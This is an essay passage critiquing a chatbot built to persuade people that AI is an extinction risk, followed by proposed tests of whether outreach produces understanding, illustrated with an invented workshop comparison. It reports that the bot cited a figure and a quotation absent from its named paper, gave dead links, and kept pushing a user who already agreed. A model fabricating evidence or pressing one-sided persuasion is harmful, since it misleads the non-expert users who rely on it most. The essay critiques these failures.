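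The bot then asks how helpful the answer was, on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). The first 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, one of the two groups behind the bot, presents these figures as proof that the approach works. On their joint website, the groups say that users on average "moved nearly halfway" to a complete change of mind.

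The ratings cannot support that claim, because the scale mixes two questions. If Marta, the nurse, found an answer clear and useful but still disagreed with it, she might reasonably choose 5, and the makers would count her as half persuaded. One person who chose 0 explained that they had already agreed, and some AI-safety researchers gave positive ratings although they presumably already agreed too. Samin acknowledges both oddities, but says his main concern is that people who rate an answer may differ from those who don't. The scale also cannot record that someone became less worried.

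A reader, Ian Turner, in effect posed Alexander's test when he asked whether the method depended on being right or could just as well be used to automate persuasion about the dangers of vaccines. Samin answered that it did depend on being right, because the bot nearly always discusses the actual arguments and makes valid ones. But he also said he was keeping its instructions private because somebody could alter them to make it argue for anything.

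Those two answers are in tension, though they don't quite contradict each other. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* pointed out that a bot could argue fairly even if someone else could change its code to make one that doesn't. The makers could find out whether a dishonest copy would persuade just as many people. Another commenter suggested testing how well such a bot convinces people that AI is not a great risk.

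The joint website also claims that "when both sides have a chance to present their arguments, our side wins". If true, this would be a strong sign that the method is asymmetric, but the website's makers offer little evidence for it. Besides the ratings, Samin's page on the funding site Manifund mentions that he and his colleagues changed the minds of three out of four people they talked to at an event for enthusiasts of fast AI development. In AI Impacts' polls, estimates of the risk tended to fall when people saw counterarguments, though nobody answered those counterarguments.

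The bot also made things up. A user, titotal, reported that it had cited a figure of 69% and a quotation that do not appear in the paper it named, and that every link in its answer was dead. He called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin replied that the page warns about false links, that such questions are rare, and that elsewhere in the same conversation the bot had said surveys do not show most researchers giving extinction a high probability. Those points count in the bot's favour, since a bot designed only to win would have left out the last. But invented evidence is worst for the people the bot is meant to serve, who use it because they don't know the field and so can't easily spot what is false.

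Visitors also criticised how the bot behaved in conversation. One said the site's evident aim of convincing people put them on their guard, as Friestad and Wright would expect. Another already believed that building such AI was like playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and that people should stop. The bot kept trying to convince them that the sixth was loaded too. A tool meant to help people consider the risk would have left this person alone or asked why they thought one chamber was empty.

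When somebody suggested that the site should say it cared about the visitor's opinion, Samin answered that this would be misleading. He was "slightly more interested" in learning what convinces people than in what they are curious about. He was honest about what the data is for. If the bot's makers use it to improve the bot, the bot will get better at convincing people, but it will get better at helping them judge only if what convinces them also happens to help them judge.

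A member of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed asking people before and after a chat to name three likely causes of human extinction, and counting those who added AI or moved it up the list as converted. Samin liked the idea. This measure would be better than the helpfulness scale because it records a starting point, but it still counts only movement towards greater concern about AI. Somebody on another thread suggested measuring how many people go on to study the argument in detail, which is more promising for messages of this kind because a bad argument would at worst waste some of their time.

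### Four signs that people have considered the argument

The most direct way for an outsider to check whether listeners have considered an argument is to ask them to explain it and then explain the best objection to it. A speaker could cheat by teaching them a weak objection, so someone sceptical of the argument should judge the answers.

A fair account of the risk should lead some people who start with very high estimates to lower them, so it also helps to check who did. At Harvard, none of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the risk lowered their estimate after Soares's talk. This is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove they were pressured, because a good argument can move every newcomer in the same direction.

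It is harder to tell whether speakers welcome disagreement, because most say they do. Harvard EA's *2018–19 Vision*, a student group's plan, repeats the advice to treat outreach as an offer people can take or leave, and to ask whether a listener now knows enough to tell if the idea interests her. By that standard, outreach succeeds even if someone leaves uninterested, provided they have good reasons. An observer could note whether the speaker answers objections or changes the subject, and whether people who decline to sign anything are invited back. Someone unconnected with the event could also ask audience members privately whether they held back any objections.

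The last test is for the speaker. Before the event he writes down his estimate and the step in his argument he finds weakest, and afterwards he writes down what he learned. "I should explain shutdown before goals" is a useful lesson about the audience, but "I had no answer to the woman who runs a power station" is a lesson about the argument, which is closer to what Toner had in mind. He needn't change his mind often, but if every lesson from 50 talks has been about slides, he probably hasn't been listening for problems with his argument.

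The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the tests might work. An organisation holds a workshop for 40 people on Saturday. The speaker describes the Hugging Face break-in, shows a frightening film, quotes some famous scientists and hands out a petition. Everything he says is true. On Sunday a colleague teaches another 40 people, who read two short articles arguing opposite sides during the session and summarise them for each other before discussing them. Both groups answer the same questions before and after their session. A marker scores the explanations without knowing which day each person attended or whether they wrote their answers before or after the session.

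| People out of 40 | Before, on either day | After Saturday | After Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority | 16 | 28 | 19 |
| Can explain the argument | 10 | 11 | 27 |
| Can explain the best objection | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Lowered their estimate of the risk | Not applicable | 1 | 9 |

Saturday looks like a great success if the organisation counts supporters, because agreement rose from 40% to 70%. The number who could explain the argument rose by one, and only 2 of the 12 new supporters can explain it. Of the 28 people who now agree, 8 can explain the argument (29%), as can 3 of the 12 who don't agree (25%), so agreement is almost no guide to whether somebody understands it.

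On Sunday, 6 people became supporters, 5 of whom can explain the argument, and 3 earlier supporters withdrew. If parliament were voting on Monday, a campaigner would have good reason to prefer Saturday's result.

Suppose all the new supporters join the campaign, and its main leaflet contains a serious mistake. Suppose also that each new member who understands the argument has a 10% chance of noticing the mistake and speaking up, independently of the others, and that those who don't understand it have no chance. The chance that at least one of Saturday's recruits does so is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Although there are half as many of Sunday's recruits, their chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

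The tests show whether an event explained the risk or recruited for a cause. Saturday's organisers could honestly tell a funder that they had won 12 supporters, but not that they had helped 12 people understand the risk. The tests do not show whether the argument is true, since people can understand a false argument.
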